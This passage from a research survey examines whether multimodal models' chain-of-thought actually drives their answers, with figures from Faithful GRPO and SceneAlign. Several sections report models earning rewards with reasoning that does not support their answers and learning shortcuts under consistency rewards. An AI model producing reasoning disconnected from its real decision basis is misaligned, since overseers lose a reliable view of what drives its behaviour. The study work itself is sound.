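Depending on its written reasoning didn't improve the driving model's score. It scored 72.1 percent when it reasoned before deciding and 73.5 percent when trained without written reasoning. A version trained to decide first and explain afterwards scored 74.5 percent. Its explanation comes too late to affect the decision, so any benefit from explaining must come from training. As with the bird model that predicted concepts as a side task, learning to produce the intermediate text may help a little even if the model doesn't use it to answer.

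An agent can also be right to resist an edit. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested an agent on 400 choices between two actions in simulated household tasks, inserting a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the argument 81.75 percent of the time, and the trained one 28.25 percent. The trained agent still benefited from its own reasoning, since its accuracy fell from 86.5 to 80.75 percent when it had to choose without writing any. Training had therefore made it better at rejecting a bad argument without disconnecting its choices from its reasoning.

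### Rewards for agreement

Several methods reward a model when its reasoning and answer agree. An outcome reward doesn't require this agreement, and *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes models that earn the reward with reasoning that doesn't support the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that the share of responses whose reasoning was correct and matched the answer often declined during reinforcement learning, even on unaltered questions.

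*Faithful GRPO* (2026) measured the problem on visual spatial questions and compared several ways of adding rewards for consistency and grounding (whether the reasoning fits the image).

| Training | Right answers | Reasoning and answer disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Both rewards added to the total | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Both rewards multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Consistency only, normalised separately | 66.2% | 0.5% |
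| Consistency and grounding, normalised separately | 67.2% | 1.7% |

As in chess, the text improved far more than the answers. Simply summing the rewards removed most of the contradictions but did not improve the answers. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO also does, almost eliminated contradictions and raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points.

Other methods test whether the answer can be recovered from the reasoning. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question and have the model answer again from the same reasoning. The model loses reward if the two answers conflict. Accuracy rose by 2.2 percent on video questions and 1.5 percent on mathematical ones, compared with plain GRPO. This discourages the model from favoring a particular letter, but reasoning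 that names the right option would pass however the model arrived at it. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) gives right answers a bonus when the reasoning makes the correct answer more likely under a slowly updated reference model. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize individual steps that lack support but keep the credit for valid ones, and report fewer hallucinations with equal or better accuracy.

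### Why agreement is weaker than dependence

A model can make its reasoning and answer agree by adjusting either one. Suppose three models answer the cup question. The first reads the relation from the image and bases its answer on that relation. The second takes both the relation and the answer from the question's wording, assuming that the object named first is on the left. The third takes the relation from the wording and then copies it into the answer.

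| Source of the relation | Source of the answer | Agreement | Answer changes with the relation | Uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Relation | 100% | Yes | No |
| Wording | Wording | 100% | No | Yes |
| Wording | Relation | 100% | Yes | Yes |

All three models get the same consistency reward. Editing the relation reveals the problem with the second model but not the third. To reveal the third model's problem, the experimenter has to swap the boxes, delete the relation, and check whether the model writes a new relation that fits the swapped boxes.

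The same weakness affects the toy example. The mixed policy sometimes writes "right of" and answers "yes", so a consistency reward would penalize it. But it could avoid the penalty by taking the relation from the wording and keeping its accurate boxes. SpatialThinker's grader never checks relations, so this change would not lower the score it gives. The policy would then earn the full consistency reward and still beat the image policy by 0.02. A grader that compared the relation with the boxes would detect the mismatch.

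Li and colleagues, whose StructReward method includes a small bonus for agreement, note that it is not evidence that the internal reasoning is faithful.

A reward can also directly favor steps that the answer depends on. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) changes the network's parameters to disturb the computation behind a step, and gives the step more credit if the model's confidence in its answer changes a lot. This is closer to the edit test than a consistency reward is. However, the third model in the table would also do well, because its answer depends on the relation it wrote.

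Rewarding or penalizing a model's reasoning text during training can make the text less informative about what drives the model's behavior. In one experiment in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a model received credit only if its answer was correct and its reasoning was consistent with that answer, and the model learned to rely on shortcuts.

### SceneAlign

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SceneAlign*, use edited scene graphs to train models rather than to test them. For each question about a photograph, GPT-4o writes a scene graph. The model being trained then writes a good line of reasoning from the image, the graph and the correct answer. To produce bad reasoning, a program changes part of the graph in one of four ways:

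- Swap reverses a relation, so that "man looks at motorcycle" becomes "motorcycle looks at man".
- Replace substitutes another object from the scene, so that the man holds a window instead of a sheet of paper.
- Shorten removes an important object or relation.
- Overthink adds an irrelevant detail.

The model writes new reasoning from each altered graph. Wang and colleagues keep graphs that overlap 30 to 70 percent with the original and choose three varied examples per question. They then apply Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the good reasoning more likely relative to the bad without generating and scoring new responses as GRPO does.

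They compared the result with supervised fine-tuning on the good reasoning alone. The table gives unweighted averages over the seven benchmarks, using the overall score where a benchmark has several scores.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on good reasoning | SceneAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 60.2 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
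| InternVL3-8B | 57.5 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 47.3 | 49.9 | 52.2 |

SceneAlign beat fine-tuning by 1.1 to 2.3 points in all five models. The largest gain in the paper was 24 points, for the smallest model on HallusionBench. Most of that gain came from learning good reasoning, since fine-tuning alone added 19 points.

The ablations suggest that the gain depends on which bad examples are used and how many. For the 3-billion-parameter model, leaving out swap lowered the average by 1.5 points, leaving out replace or overthink by about 1.3, and leaving out shorten by 0.6. Changing only relations gave an average of 55.9, the same as changing only objects, and changing only attributes gave 55.2, although Wang and colleagues report that relations matter most. For the 7-billion-parameter model, choosing the bad examples at random gave 58.2 and using one per question gave 58.4, both below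 fine-tuning without any bad examples.

The good and bad reasoning also differ in more than the graph, because the model sees the image and the correct answer only when it writes the good version. Training could therefore favor reasoning that reaches the right answer, regardless of how it describes the scene. Two earlier methods that contrast reasoning for right and wrong answers averaged only 49.8 and 49.7 on LLaVA-Next-8B, which is some evidence that the altered graphs help. A better control would be reasoning written from the unaltered graph, also without the image or the answer.

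Not all the bad examples contain errors. In the paper's illustration of overthink, the program adds that a building stands behind the motorcycle, which is true, and the reasoning still correctly concludes that the man is inspecting the motorcycle. Training against such an example teaches the model to leave out irrelevant facts rather than to avoid false ones.

Wang and colleagues describe the trained models' reasoning as more faithful, but their results tables contain only benchmark scores. The swap operation would also be a good test of whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They could reverse a relation partway through a model's reasoning, let the model finish, and compare how often the reversal changes the answer before and after training.
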